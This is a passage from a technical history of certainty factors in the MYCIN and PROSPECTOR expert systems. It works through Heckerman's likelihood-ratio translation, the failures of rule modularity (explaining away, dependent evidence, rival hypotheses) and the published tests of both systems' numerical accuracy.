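A ratio of 2 becomes a CF of 0.5, a ratio of 5 becomes 0.8 and a ratio of 100 becomes 0.99. A ratio of 1/2 becomes −0.5.

### The proof for van Melle's formula

Let X and Y be two certainty factors with likelihood ratios L₁ and L₂. The claim is that van Melle's formula, applied to X and Y, always returns the certainty factor of L₁ × L₂.

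If both factors are positive, 1 − X is 1/L₁ and 1 − Y is 1/L₂. The formula gives

X + Y − XY = 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y) = 1 − 1/(L₁L₂)

If both are negative, 1 + X is L₁ and 1 + Y is L₂, and the formula gives

X + Y + XY = (1 + X)(1 + Y) − 1 = L₁L₂ − 1

If X is positive and Y is negative, the top of van Melle's fraction is

X + Y = (1 − 1/L₁) + (L₂ − 1) = L₂ − 1/L₁

The denominator is 1 minus the smaller of |X| and |Y|. Since 1 − |X| is 1/L₁ and 1 − |Y| is L₂, the denominator is the larger of 1/L₁ and L₂.

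- If L₁L₂ is at least 1, then L₂ is the larger. Dividing by it gives 1 − 1/(L₁L₂).
- If L₁L₂ is below 1, then 1/L₁ is the larger. Dividing by it gives L₁L₂ − 1.

In every case but one, the result is the certainty factor of the product. The exception is combining 1 with −1, which corresponds to multiplying an infinite ratio by zero.

The two findings that gave 0.375 or 0.625 now have ratios of 2 and 1/2, which cancel, so the probability stays at 0.5 in either order. When one rule of 0.8 opposed a belief of 0.999, the ratios were 0.2 and 1,000, and their product is 200. Van Melle's 0.995 corresponds exactly to a ratio of 200, while the 1975 formula's 0.199 corresponds to 1.25. Van Melle's removal of the veto had made the formula agree exactly with Bayes' theorem for conditionally independent evidence.

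### What the choice of reading changes

A rule with a CF of 0.7 removes 70% of the doubt under the 1975 definition, but multiplies the odds by 3.3 in Heckerman's translation. The table applies each reading to several priors. The last column uses another scale that also meets Heckerman's conditions, CF = (L − 1)/(L + 1).

| Prior | Posterior, 1975 definition | Posterior, CF = 1 − 1/L | Posterior, CF = (L − 1)/(L + 1) |
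|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

With a prior of 0.1, a rule with a certainty factor of 0.7 gives a probability of infection of 0.73 under the 1975 definition and 0.27 under Heckerman's translation. A doctor would be fairly confident of the infection in the first case and think it unlikely in the second. The two probabilities converge only as the prior approaches 1, whereas MYCIN's builders had assumed low priors.

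This matters because, according to Heckerman, the team collected certainty factors as rough posterior probabilities, but the program combined them as updates. In the earlier example, two conditionally independent findings would each raise the probability of a hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.7, and together to 0.998. Each has a likelihood ratio of about 231. MYCIN's combined certainty factor of 0.91 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 11, which would raise the same prior to 0.10. To represent what the doctor believed, each rule would have needed a certainty factor of about 0.996.

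### More than one translation

Heckerman's proof does not establish that a CF of 0.7 means a likelihood ratio of 3.3. Setting 1 − X equal to 1/√L would satisfy van Melle's formula just as well, because if likelihood ratios multiply, so do their square roots. On that scale, 0.7 means a ratio of 11, which raises a prior of 0.1 to 0.55. The formula determines how certainty factors combine, but not how strong the evidence behind each one is.

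Other scales change the combining function too. Richard Duda, one of PROSPECTOR's designers, had worked in 1975 with the quantity (L − 1)/(L + 1), which combines by

(X + Y) / (1 + XY)

Duda noticed that this formula was close to MYCIN's function and treated it as an approximation. Heckerman considered neither better, because both met the conditions. Two factors of 0.5 give 0.8 by Duda's formula and 0.75 by MYCIN's. The results differ most when one factor is close to 1 and the other is even closer to −1, where MYCIN's result approaches −1/2 and Duda's approaches −1/3.

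Heckerman also described a family of scales that behave quite differently. At one extreme of the family, the strongest piece of evidence almost entirely determines the result. In one member, two factors of 0.5 combine to only 0.6. He suggested that this might explain why MYCIN's builders had worried that weak evidence added up to certainty too fast. They may have been thinking of a scale like this one while their program used another.

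A certainty factor has a definite meaning only if the expert was asked a precise question. Heckerman proposed asking how often the finding occurs with the disease and how often without it, or asking the expert to imagine that the hypothesis has a prior of 1/2 and give its posterior after the finding. A doctor who answers 0.7 to the second question implies a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which Heckerman's formula converts to a CF of 0.57.

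The same care applies to what users enter. Heckerman considered a physician who asks a patient about heavy drinking and has to enter the strength of that evidence into a liver-disease program. Suppose the physician put the chance of heavy drinking at 0.5 beforehand and at 0.3 after the patient denied it, while the program's own prior is 0.2. If the physician enters 0.3, the program will treat the denial as evidence of heavy drinking. If the physician instead enters the change in odds, a ratio of 3/7, the program lowers its 0.2 to about 0.1. Heckerman therefore thought update measures were still useful in a program built on probability theory.

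### Certainty factors and PROSPECTOR's odds

PROSPECTOR multiplied the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio for each finding, so under Heckerman's translation it accumulated evidence in the same way as van Melle's method. For example, the rule that infers a hypabyssal region from the form of its igneous rocks has an LS of 300 and an LN of 0.0001, which become certainty factors of 0.9967 and −0.9999. Hájek had reached a similar conclusion without using probability. Schocken and Kleindorfer report that he started from a set of plausible combining functions and showed that the degrees of belief in the two systems were isomorphic, meaning that each number in one system corresponds to a number in the other, and combining corresponding numbers gives corresponding results.

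The conversion also shows how differently the two sets of experts used their scales. MYCIN's doctors favoured 0.8 and 0.2, which translate into likelihood ratios of 5 and 1.25. PROSPECTOR's example rules have ratios of 200, 300 and 800, which would translate into certainty factors between 0.995 and 0.999. Geological evidence may be stronger than bacteriological evidence, but a factor of 60 between typical strong rules is hard to believe. The doctors were probably not giving likelihood ratios on this scale. The scale would also have been awkward for strong evidence, because rounding 0.997 to 1 would have turned a strong clue into proof.

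In *Different Notions of Uncertainty in Quasi-Probabilistic Models*, Van der Gaag counted two methods as equivalent if they rank the final hypotheses in the same order when given the same rules. By that test, MYCIN and PROSPECTOR are equivalent only while the evidence is known to be present, because a failed rule can lower belief in a hypothesis in PROSPECTOR but does nothing in MYCIN. Van der Gaag observed that one PROSPECTOR rule therefore corresponds roughly to two MYCIN rules, and concluded that a designer cannot simply replace one kind of number with the other.

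In Heckerman's example, a program judges whether someone does social work. Liking parties supports "extrovert" with 0.8, liking solo backpacking trips counts against "extrovert" with −0.5, and being an extrovert supports "does social work" with 0.4. If the only evidence is that the person likes solo backpacking, MYCIN leaves "does social work" at 0. If not being an extrovert counts against social work with −0.4, Duda's scale gives −0.2.

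### Chains of rules

MYCIN multiplied certainty factors along a chain, so a conclusion with a CF of 0.7 that feeds a rule of 0.8 yields 0.56. Heckerman worked out what probability theory gives instead. Let K be the ratio by which the earlier evidence has multiplied the odds of the intermediate conclusion, and let LS and LN be the next rule's ratios for when that conclusion is true and when it is false. If the earlier evidence bears on the final hypothesis only through the intermediate conclusion, the odds of the final hypothesis change by

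[K × LS × (1 − LN) + LN × (LS − 1)] / [K × (1 − LN) + LS − 1]

A CF of 0.7 gives K = 3.33, and a CF of 0.8 gives LS = 5. The result then depends on LN, a number that MYCIN did not require.

| LN of the next rule | Certainty factor of the final hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 |

With an LN of 0, the formula reduces to the product of the two certainty factors, as in MYCIN. An LN of 0 means that the hypothesis is impossible unless the intermediate conclusion is true. But MYCIN ignored failed rules, which amounts to an LN of 1, and in that case an uncertain conclusion should have no effect on the hypothesis. MYCIN's arithmetic for uncertain premises and its treatment of false ones rest on opposite assumptions. Heckerman argued in the 1980s that MYCIN's function for chains could have no probabilistic interpretation, and later called it a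 close approximation. Both descriptions can be defended, since the approximation is good when LN is near 0 and poor when it is near 1.

Under the 1975 definition, multiplication needs a similar condition. Adams considered cases in which everybody with the final hypothesis has the intermediate one, and everybody with the intermediate one has the evidence. Ordinary posteriors multiply along such a chain, and van der Gaag proved that MYCIN's measures do too, although Adams had thought they would not. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients 500 have a finding, 200 of those have a syndrome, and 100 of those have a disease. The finding supports the syndrome with an MB of 0.25, and the syndrome supports the disease with an MB of 0.444, so the product is 0.111. Direct calculation gives the same result, since the finding raises the probability of the disease from 0.1 to 0.2, which is an MB of 0.111.

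Few of MYCIN's chains had this nested form. One that did not went from a streptococcus found in the throat to "not group D". Nesting would require every organism outside group D to be a streptococcus, and *E. coli* is not one. Adams thought MYCIN had avoided serious trouble because its chains were short and its hypotheses simple, and he expected the model to do worse in many other fields.

### "And" and "or"

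Taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or" is harder to justify. Adams noted that with certainty factors, as with PROSPECTOR's probabilities, the minimum can give positive support to an impossible combination of conditions, but did not pursue this because the two functions seemed to play a small part in MYCIN. Van der Gaag disagreed because MYCIN used them every time it applied a rule with more than one condition.

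B. P. Wise and Max Henrion had suggested that the functions assume the strongest possible overlap between the conditions. That assumption makes the minimum correct for probabilities, but van der Gaag showed that it is not enough for certainty factors, because they measure changes in probability. Every streptococcus is gram-positive, so "streptococcus and gram-positive" is the same claim as "streptococcus". Suppose some evidence raises the probability of streptococcus from 0.1 to 0.55 and the probability that the organism is gram-positive from 0.6 to 0.7. The measures of belief are then 0.5 and 0.25. The combined claim should also have a measure of belief of 0.5, but taking the minimum gives 0.25. Van der Gaag doubted that any natural set of assumptions would make these functions consistent with the 1975 definitions.

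## When can uncertain rules be combined one at a time?

A program can safely combine uncertain rules one at a time only if the number on each rule stays correct whatever else is already known. Van Melle's formula relies on this, since it agrees with Bayes' theorem only when the findings are conditionally independent. Changing the formula does not remove the problem. Heckerman and Horvitz argued that the problem comes from attaching numbers to if-then rules, and that every method they knew of that did this had similar limits.

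### Why a certain rule stands alone

Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Heckerman divided modularity into two principles. Under the principle of detachment, a program that has established a rule's premise may draw the conclusion no matter how it established the premise. Under the principle of locality, it may do so no matter what else it has established. Any rule whose evidence proves its conclusion, such as the rule that parallel lines do not intersect, obeys both principles, because no later fact can invalidate the proof.

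The number on an uncertain rule summarises its exceptions without listing them. The 0.7 on MYCIN's streptococcus rule allows for other round, gram-positive bacteria that grow in chains. Another fact may show that a patient is one of the exceptions, or that the usual exceptions do not apply, and 0.7 is then wrong for that patient. Heckerman gave the example of a burglar alarm, which sometimes fails to sound during a burglary for reasons nobody has listed. Compressing those reasons into one probability loses information, so two uncertain rules may interact in ways that their numbers do not show.

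### Clancey's umbrella

William Clancey ran into this with the umbrella rules in his memo of March 1976. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints them with the certainty factors he thought were valid:

- If the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain, expect rain (0.1).
- If it is summer, expect rain (−0.9).
- If there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1).

He then compared the 1975 formula's result for each combination with his own conclusion. With all three findings, the supporting rules combine to give 0.19 and the opposing rule subtracts 0.9, so the result is −0.71, whereas Clancey's own figure was 0.5.

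| Findings | Computed CF | Clancey's CF | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, summer and clouds | −0.71 | 0.5 | wrong |
| Forecast and summer | −0.80 | 0.21 | wrong |
| Summer and clouds | −0.80 | none given | wrong |
| Forecast and clouds | 0.19 | none given | acceptable |

Van Melle's later formula makes the error larger, since it gives −0.88 for the three findings together.

Clancey traced the problem to the clouds and the forecast, which were much stronger evidence of rain to him in summer, when he expected neither, than in winter, when both are common. The difference can be large, as some invented frequencies show. Suppose every rainy day is cloudy, and so are 90% of dry winter days but only 10% of dry summer days. In winter, clouds have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or 1.11, which is a CF of exactly 0.1 in Heckerman's translation. In summer the ratio is 10 and the CF is 0.9.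 The rule "if there are many clouds, expect rain" has only one CF, so it can't be accurate in both seasons.

Clancey's own figures are somewhat flawed, because he used a definition of belief from Webster's dictionary, the degree to which somebody accepts a conclusion. The program combined updates to belief, not degrees of belief. His main point still holds, because no single number for clouds could match his opinion in both seasons, whichever of the two it measured.

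The memo also proposed a test for modularity. Suppose two rules with the same conclusion have the same CF, and an expert combines each in his head with a third rule. If he reaches different answers, the three rules are not modular. For rules to be modular, the CF an expert would give to any set of findings that can occur together must equal the CF that the combining function computes from the separate rules. Ten rules for one conclusion have 1,013 combinations of two or more, so nobody could check them all by hand. Clancey admitted that he had long assumed a rule was modular because it looked like a discrete object.

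### Counting one source several times

The clouds and forecast in Clancey's example counted for too little, whereas findings that repeat each other count for too much. In the earlier example of the two slide readers, a program that counted the colleague's copied reading as new evidence reached 0.64 instead of 0.31. Counting a second copy would raise the figure to 0.88, although nobody has looked at the slide again.

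*Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems* (Henrion, 1986) takes an example from that year's news. A radio bulletin reports that the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant may have killed several thousand people. You doubt it at first but believe it more as other stations and the newspapers report the same thing. A couple of days later you learn that they all relied on one wire-service report, which relied on a single unconfirmed telephone interview from Moscow, and your belief falls again. Henrion observed that most people can reason this way without technical vocabulary, but that none of the better-known schemes for uncertain rules could distinguish independent reports from reports that share a source.

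Rules can represent a shared source if their author knows about it in advance. Suppose several reports rely on one interview, and each supports "thousands dead" with a certainty factor of 0.6. Three reports, each with its own rule, then combine to give 0.94. An author who knew about the interview could instead write rules by which each report supports "the interview took place" with 0.8, and another by which the interview supports "thousands dead" with 0.75. One report still gives 0.6, but three give only 0.74, and no number of reports can raise the total above 0.75. Heckerman credited the certainty factor model with this advantage over the idiot-Bayes model, which has no intermediate conclusions.

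That remedy fails in Henrion's story because the listener learns about the interview only after the reports have come in. The rules were fixed before the consultation began, and a program that has already added up three reports has no rule for removing two of them from the total.

### What modularity requires

Heckerman worked out exactly what has to be true for a rule's number never to change. In terms of likelihood ratios, modularity means that a finding's ratio is the same whatever other evidence e the program already has:

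P(E | H, e) / P(E | not H, e) = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

This equation alone does not guarantee conditional independence, because both probabilities on the left could change in proportion. But modularity also fixes the rule's ratio for the absence of the finding. PROSPECTOR's LS and LN together determine how common a finding is when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, so fixing both ratios also fixes those two frequencies. The other evidence must therefore be unrelated to the finding both among cases where the hypothesis is true and among cases where it is false. This makes modularity equivalent to conditional independence, unless the finding is irrelevant to the hypothesis.

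This covers rules that share a conclusion. For a whole network, Heckerman limited his method to trees, in which evidence cannot reach a hypothesis by more than one path. MYCIN's network was not a tree, and its builders had added special procedures for multiple paths.

Independence of the evidence among cases where the hypothesis is false is hard to achieve when there are several rival hypotheses. Heckerman and Horvitz showed this in their 1987 conference paper *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, using three opaque jars of jelly beans. Jar 1 holds one white bean and one black, jar 2 holds two white and jar 3 holds two black. You get one jar at random and draw beans from it, putting each one back.

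If the first bean is black, the probability of jar 1 stays at 1/3. Half the beans in jar 1 are black, and so are half the beans in the other two jars taken together, so the rule "if black, then jar 1" should have a CF of 0. But if you have drawn a white bean first, jar 3 is impossible, and a black bean then rules out jar 2 as well, so the same rule should have a CF of 1.

Draws from any one jar are independent. If we know only that the jar is not jar 1, the draws are dependent, because the jar could be jar 2 or jar 3 and the first bean shows which. Heckerman and Horvitz found a set of rules that handles two draws correctly for jar 1, but it has six rules, including separate ones for black then white and white then black.

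### The theorem about rival hypotheses

A small dispute over how serious this problem is in general began with the 1981 proof that Quinlan cited. Pednault, Zucker and Muresan considered three or more hypotheses that were mutually exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Following PROSPECTOR, they assumed that the findings were independent given each hypothesis and also given that it was false. They concluded that no evidence could then change the probability of any hypothesis. If they were right, the probabilistic part of PROSPECTOR could not use evidence to choose among such hypotheses.

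The philosopher Clark Glymour disproved the claim in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating* (1985) with a counterexample. It has three hypotheses, each with a probability of 1/3, and two findings. The first finding is like the toss of a fair coin and is unrelated to the hypotheses. The second always occurs when hypothesis 1 is true and never occurs otherwise. Both independence assumptions hold, yet the second finding raises the probability of hypothesis 1 from 1/3 to 1.

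Glymour traced the mistake to an algebraic error in Hussain's 1972 derivation of a theorem that Pednault and colleagues had borrowed. The journal printed Glymour's note with the line "Recommended by E. Pednault". Because his example relies on evidence that rules out the other hypotheses entirely, Glymour left open whether the 1981 claim would hold if no evidence ever reduced a hypothesis's probability to zero.

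Rodney Johnson of the US Naval Research Laboratory answered in June 1985 that it would not. In *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, he kept Glymour's coin toss but gave the other finding a probability of 1/2 under hypothesis 1, 1/3 under hypothesis 2 and 1/6 under hypothesis 3. This finding rules out no hypothesis and the assumptions still hold, yet observing it raises the probability of hypothesis 1 from 1/3 to 1/2.

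Johnson also noticed that only one finding in each example changed any probabilities, and proved that under the assumptions of Pednault and colleagues, at most one finding can change the probability of any given hypothesis.

The proof is short. Take two findings and n hypotheses. For each hypothesis H, the two independence assumptions together give

P(E₁)P(E₂) − P(E₁)P(E₂ and H) − P(E₁ and H)P(E₂) = P(E₁ and E₂)[1 − P(H)] − P(E₁ and E₂ and H)

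Adding up these equations for all n hypotheses gives

(n − 2) × P(E₁)P(E₂) = (n − 2) × P(E₁ and E₂)

With only two hypotheses, both sides of the equation are 0, so it places no constraint on the findings. With three or more, we can divide by n − 2, which shows that the findings must be independent in the whole population as well as among cases where H is true and among cases where H is false. As van der Gaag later pointed out about Adams's assumptions, two findings can meet all three conditions only if at least one of them is irrelevant to H.

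Different findings can still change the probabilities of different hypotheses. In a four-hypothesis example, Johnson had one finding change the probabilities of hypotheses 1 and 2 and the other change those of 3 and 4. With three hypotheses, only one finding can be relevant. Any finding that makes one hypothesis more probable must make another less probable, so each relevant finding affects at least two of the three, and two such findings would always share a hypothesis. Because each relevant finding needs at least two hypotheses of its own, a list of ten possible organisms allows at most five relevant findings.

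Real findings do not satisfy these assumptions, so a program that makes them anyway will get wrong answers. Suppose an infection is due to organism A, B or C, each with a probability of 1/3. One finding occurs in 90% of A and B infections and 10% of C infections. A second finding occurs in 90% of A and C infections and 10% of B infections. The findings are independent within each organism, and the patient has both.

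| Organism | Correct probability | Probability from multiplying likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Each finding occurs in half of the infections that are not A, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 for A, and multiplying the two ratios raises the odds of A from 1/2 to 1.62. But B usually produces one finding without the other, and so does C. Infections that are not A therefore show both findings only 9% of the time, compared with the 25% that independence would predict, and the correct joint ratio is 9. When the ratios are multiplied separately for each hypothesis, the probabilities of A, B and C add up to only about 0.8, and a program that handles each hypothesis on its own would not detect the error.

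Johnson proposed keeping only the assumption that the findings are independent given each hypothesis. The program multiplies each organism's prior by the probabilities of the findings given that organism, then divides by the total, which gives the correct column of the table. To show why this is the more plausible assumption, Johnson used the example of two instruments that measure the same quantity with independent errors. Their readings are independent given the true value, but they still tend to agree given only that the true value is not 5.

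A rule can then no longer be applied on its own, because the effect of a finding on A depends on how common the finding is with B and C. This is also the idiot-Bayes model that MYCIN's builders had wanted to avoid. Duda, Hart and Nilsson had stated their assumptions for a single hypothesis and its negation. Johnson did not blame them, but called it a mistake to apply both assumptions to a list of rival hypotheses. MYCIN had such lists, including the possible identities of an organism, and Heckerman noted that the program broke the restriction.

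### When one finding has two possible causes

Rival hypotheses can cause problems for combining rules one at a time even when they are not mutually exclusive. In 1983, J. H. Kim and Pearl published a story about a Mr Holmes, whose neighbour phones to say that his burglar alarm is sounding. As he hurries home, he remembers that an earthquake once set it off, and then the car radio reports an earthquake. The news makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. Researchers call this "explaining away".

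Heckerman turned a version of the story into rules. Two neighbours phone. One is a practical joker, whose call supports "alarm" with a CF of 0.5, and the other is more reliable, so that call supports it with 0.9. The alarm supports "burglary" with 0.99. Together the calls give sensible CFs of 0.95 for the alarm and 0.94 for a burglary. Heckerman then added that a newscast supports "earthquake" with 0.9998 and that an earthquake supports "alarm" with 0.95. The newscast raises the CF for the alarm to 0.998 and the CF for a burglary to 0.99, when it should have lowered the CF for a burglary. Even if nobody had phoned, the newscast would give a burglary a CF of 0.94.

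The arithmetic follows the principle of detachment, which lets the program pass on a belief in the alarm without regard to its source. In his explanation, Pearl distinguished diagnostic inferences, which go from effect to cause (from a phone call to an alarm), from predictive inferences, which go from cause to effect (from an earthquake to an alarm). If a diagnostic inference has raised belief in the alarm, belief in its causes should rise too. If a predictive inference has raised it, something already explains the alarm, so belief in the other causes should not rise. A certainty factor of 0.95 on "alarm" does not indicate which kind of inference produced it.

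An obvious repair is to add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a certainty factor of −0.7. With these numbers the rule is too weak, since the value for a burglary still ends at 0.96, higher than before the newscast. A stronger rule would face Heckerman's objection that it applies even when nobody has phoned. An earthquake is evidence against a burglary only if there is an alarm to explain, so the rule violates locality.

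Heckerman and Horvitz stated the general restriction that a program usually cannot pass evidence on consistently when one finding bears on two hypotheses and other rules also bear on either of them. This excludes much of medicine, where a fever or a rash may have many causes and each cause has other signs.

MYCIN's developers could write explaining away into a rule by hand. Henrion quotes an example that Clancey discussed in 1983: if the patient has a petechial rash (pinpoint spots of bleeding under the skin) and does not have leukaemia, then *Neisseria*, a genus of bacteria that can cause meningitis, may be present. The rule excludes patients with leukaemia because leukaemia would explain the rash.

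A rule with "does not have leukaemia" as a condition works while the program diagnoses only the *Neisseria* infection. A program that also had to diagnose leukaemia would need a second rule with "does not have *Neisseria*" as a condition. It would then have to settle each diagnosis before the other, and its answer may depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Henrion objected that both rules mix one medical fact, that either disease can cause the rash, with a general principle about reasoning under uncertainty, which rule writers then have to restate for every pair of diseases.

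Reasoning in both directions carries the same risk of circularity. In another of Henrion's examples, you start sneezing in an acquaintance's house and wonder whether the cause is a cold or your cat allergy. You notice paw marks, which suggest a cat. The cat makes an allergic reaction more likely, which in turn makes a cold less likely. If a rule base has rules from "cat" to "allergy" and from "allergy" to "cat", a single paw mark can repeatedly raise belief in both. To prevent this, a program has to record where each piece of support came from, and a single number per conclusion doesn't include that information.

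### Putting dependent evidence into one rule

To address these problems, Shortliffe required MYCIN's rule writers to put dependent evidence into a single rule. The streptococcus rule does this by covering the stain, shape and growth pattern with one number. This policy is sound because the expert judges the combination directly, instead of relying on a formula that assumes how the findings interact.

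Applying the policy takes some care. Clancey proposed to fix his umbrella rules by writing one rule for all three findings together and another for the forecast and summer. On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, both rules apply, and 0.5 and 0.21 combine to 0.605. If the old summer rule is still there, the 1975 formula subtracts its 0.9 and returns −0.295. The rule writer has to add conditions such as "and there are few clouds" so that only one rule applies at a time. Clancey similarly concluded that it would be very hard to tell whether rules were modular unless no two rules for the same conclusion could succeed together.

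The number of rules then grows quickly. Three interacting findings have seven combinations in which at least one is present, six have 63 and ten have 1,023, and the expert must supply a number for each combination. Clancey had understood that Victor Yu kept his small meningitis rules separate partly to avoid writing all the combinations, though Yu denied that this was his reason. Clancey thought merging the rules would at least limit them to plausible combinations, and so reduce their number.

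The number of rules needed depends on how the dependencies among findings are arranged. Twelve findings that fall into four separate groups of three need 28 rules, which is manageable, but twelve that all interact need 4,095. The expert is then filling in nearly the full probability table that rules were meant to avoid.

Explaining away tends to produce large groups, because it connects findings that have little to do with each other. A correct rule for a burglary must mention the radio as well as the phone. Heckerman and Horvitz wrote out the rules for the Mr Holmes example, in which a phone call supports a burglary with strength 0.8 if no earthquake has been announced and 0.1 if one has. They needed four rules for the burglary and three for the earthquake. If Holmes has to piece together a garbled announcement from many small clues, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number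 of clues.

They then suppose Holmes remembers that it is the first of April and that he played a trick on this neighbour a year ago. The date has no bearing on burglars or earthquakes and affects only how far he should trust the phone call. Adding it doubles the number of rules in the rule base, but in a belief network, which they recommended instead, it changes only the probabilities for the phone call.

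## How well did the methods work in tests?

MYCIN's builders knew that its rules did not meet the independence assumptions. As Heckerman and Horvitz pointed out, Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote at the end of their 1984 book that many of the rules were not semantically modular. The program still gave good advice, and many researchers thought that the choice of formula made little difference. Wise and Henrion (2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, a paper from the mid-1980s, called this a common perception but could find no experiment that had tested it. Experiments gave mixed results. MYCIN's choice of drugs depended very little on its exact certainty factors (CFs), but the formulas could produce numbers far from the correct probabilities, especially when the evidence was strong and uncertain.

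### Simulated patients

Shortliffe and Buchanan ran the first test themselves and reported it in their 1975 paper. Real records were too incomplete to supply the probabilities, so they used simulated data on several hundred patients. They calculated each certainty factor twice, once directly from the definition, using the probability of the hypothesis given all the findings together, and once with the combining functions, adding one finding at a time. The difference between the two results is the error of the combining functions. The largest errors occurred where the findings were closely related to one another.

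In a 1986 paper, *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, Wise (2013) fitted a straight line to Shortliffe's published figures. MYCIN's numbers changed only about 51% as much as they should have, and the line accounted for 74% of the variation. The combining functions gave roughly 0.3 where the evidence justified a CF of 0.6. They usually rated strong evidence above weak evidence but understated how strong it was.

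Wise had expected an underestimate because the minimum and maximum each use only one condition. Under the 1975 definition, the accumulating function also understates the joint effect of conditionally independent findings.

### Rounding the certainty factors

In 1976 the MYCIN team argued about how much the exact numbers mattered. Clancey said that changing a rule's certainty factor (CF) by up to 0.2 did not affect which rules succeeded, as long as the CF stayed above 0.2. Yu replied, "Certainly, this is not true for the meningitis rules." Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this on the meningitis rules in 1979, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports the results.

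They ran each of ten meningitis cases several times, rounding every rule's CF to a coarser scale. A scale with five intervals allows only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a scale with two intervals allows only 0, 0.5 and 1. They did not change the combining functions. The table shows how many of the ten cases had each outcome. The therapy changed only in cases where the list of organisms also changed.

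| Intervals | Same organisms and same therapy | Different organisms but same therapy | Different organisms and different therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

With three intervals, the organisms stayed the same in five of the ten cases and the therapy stayed the same in nine. With two intervals, the organisms stayed the same in only one case, but the therapy stayed the same in seven.

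Rounding CFs to the ten-interval or five-interval scale changed MYCIN's rules less than one might expect, because many of them had CFs of 0.2 or 0.8, which lie exactly on both scales and so stayed the same. The two-interval scale changed those rules much more, rounding 0.2 to 0, which eliminated weak evidence, and 0.8 to 1, which made strong evidence conclusive.

The team gave three reasons for the stability. MYCIN's chains of rules were short and the premises were often certain, so the program rarely multiplied one uncertain number by another. Often only one rule applied to a conclusion, so the accumulating function had nothing to combine. And a single drug works against many organisms, so the list of organisms could change without changing the prescription.

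MYCIN's method of choosing organisms probably helped too. It sorted the possible organisms by CF and cut the list at the largest gap. With three organisms at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, it would keep the first two, and it would still keep them if the CFs changed to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4.

The test used only ten cases, and Clancey and Cooper changed the rules' numbers but kept the formulas the same. Their result also weakens an argument that MYCIN's defenders relied on, because if the program recommends nearly the same drugs with much cruder numbers, its good recommendations are weak evidence that the original numbers were right.

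### MYCIN against Stanford physicians

In the best-known test of MYCIN, published in 1979, Yu and colleagues gave the same ten meningitis cases to the program and to eight people at Stanford, from a medical student to faculty specialists in infectious disease. Eight outside specialists then rated each treatment without knowing that some came from a computer. They found MYCIN's choice acceptable 65% of the time, while the scores of the five faculty specialists ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. A later summary, Schocken's *Comparing the Validity of Alternative Belief Languages* (1991), gives MYCIN's score as 75% but likewise reports that all eight people at Stanford scored lower.

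This is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed as well as specialists did for meningitis. It is much weaker evidence for the certainty factor formulas, because the score also depended on the medical knowledge in the rules, the questions MYCIN asked and the procedure for choosing drugs. Nobody reran these cases with the same rules and different formulas, which would have shown how much the formulas contributed. The rounding experiment suggests that the difference in results would have been small.

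The ratings were also a crude measure. The panel rejected more than a third of the recommendations of even the best faculty specialist, so experts evidently disagreed about what was acceptable. Such a test can show that a program performs in the same range as specialists, but it is unlikely to detect a moderate error in the program's numbers.

### PROSPECTOR against geologists and random networks

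At SRI, John Gaschnig found that PROSPECTOR's ratings of exploration sites agreed closely with geologists' ratings of the same sites. The comparison has a weakness that the blinded MYCIN test avoided, because the geologists included the people who had supplied the models' rules and numbers, and model builders can adjust the numbers until the program's ratings match their own. Close agreement shows that an inference network can reproduce a geologist's judgment, but not that the judgment is correct or that the LS and LN values are real likelihood ratios.

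Yadrick and colleagues at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas tested PROSPECTOR's formulas without experts. They generated 800 small networks at random, each with two findings and one conclusion, and gave the formulas the exact probabilities. The findings were independent in half the networks and related in the other half. For each network they tried 25 combinations of answers, setting each finding's probability to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

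The test required a correct result for comparison, which is not obvious when the user is unsure about a finding. This result came from minimum cross-entropy, a method that starts from the full table of probabilities and changes it as little as possible to fit the user's answers. When the answers are certain, this is the same as applying Bayes' theorem.

Many of the random networks were strange. In some, one finding alone supported the conclusion but both findings together counted against it. PROSPECTOR's error often exceeded 0.5 in such networks, and Yadrick and colleagues excluded them as outside the range of problems the method was meant for. This left 139 networks and 3,475 test cases, in which the average error was 0.014 for independent findings and 0.022 for related ones. The largest error in each network averaged 0.055 and 0.083, respectively. PROSPECTOR's formula for separate rules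 gave the best answer in 119 of the 139 networks, even when the findings were related. The minimum was best in 14 and the maximum in 6.

These averages make PROSPECTOR look more accurate than it would be in use. Many of the networks contained evidence that barely affected the conclusion, where no program was needed, and the error grew with the strength of the evidence. Yadrick and colleagues gave an example that resembles parts of PROSPECTOR's real models. The conclusion has a prior probability of 0.05, and two independent findings have priors of 0.01 and 0.02. The first finding alone raises the probability of the conclusion to 0.60, the second alone to 0.70, and both together to 0.95.

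If the geologist is certain that both findings are present, PROSPECTOR gives 0.985, which is close to the correct 0.95. If the geologist instead gives each finding a probability of 0.5, the four possible combinations are equally likely. The conclusion has a probability of 0.95 if both findings are present, 0.59 if only the first is, 0.70 if only the second is, and 0.03 if neither is. The correct answer is the average, 0.57. PROSPECTOR multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio of about 9 for the first finding and 11 for the second, which gives a probability of 0.84.

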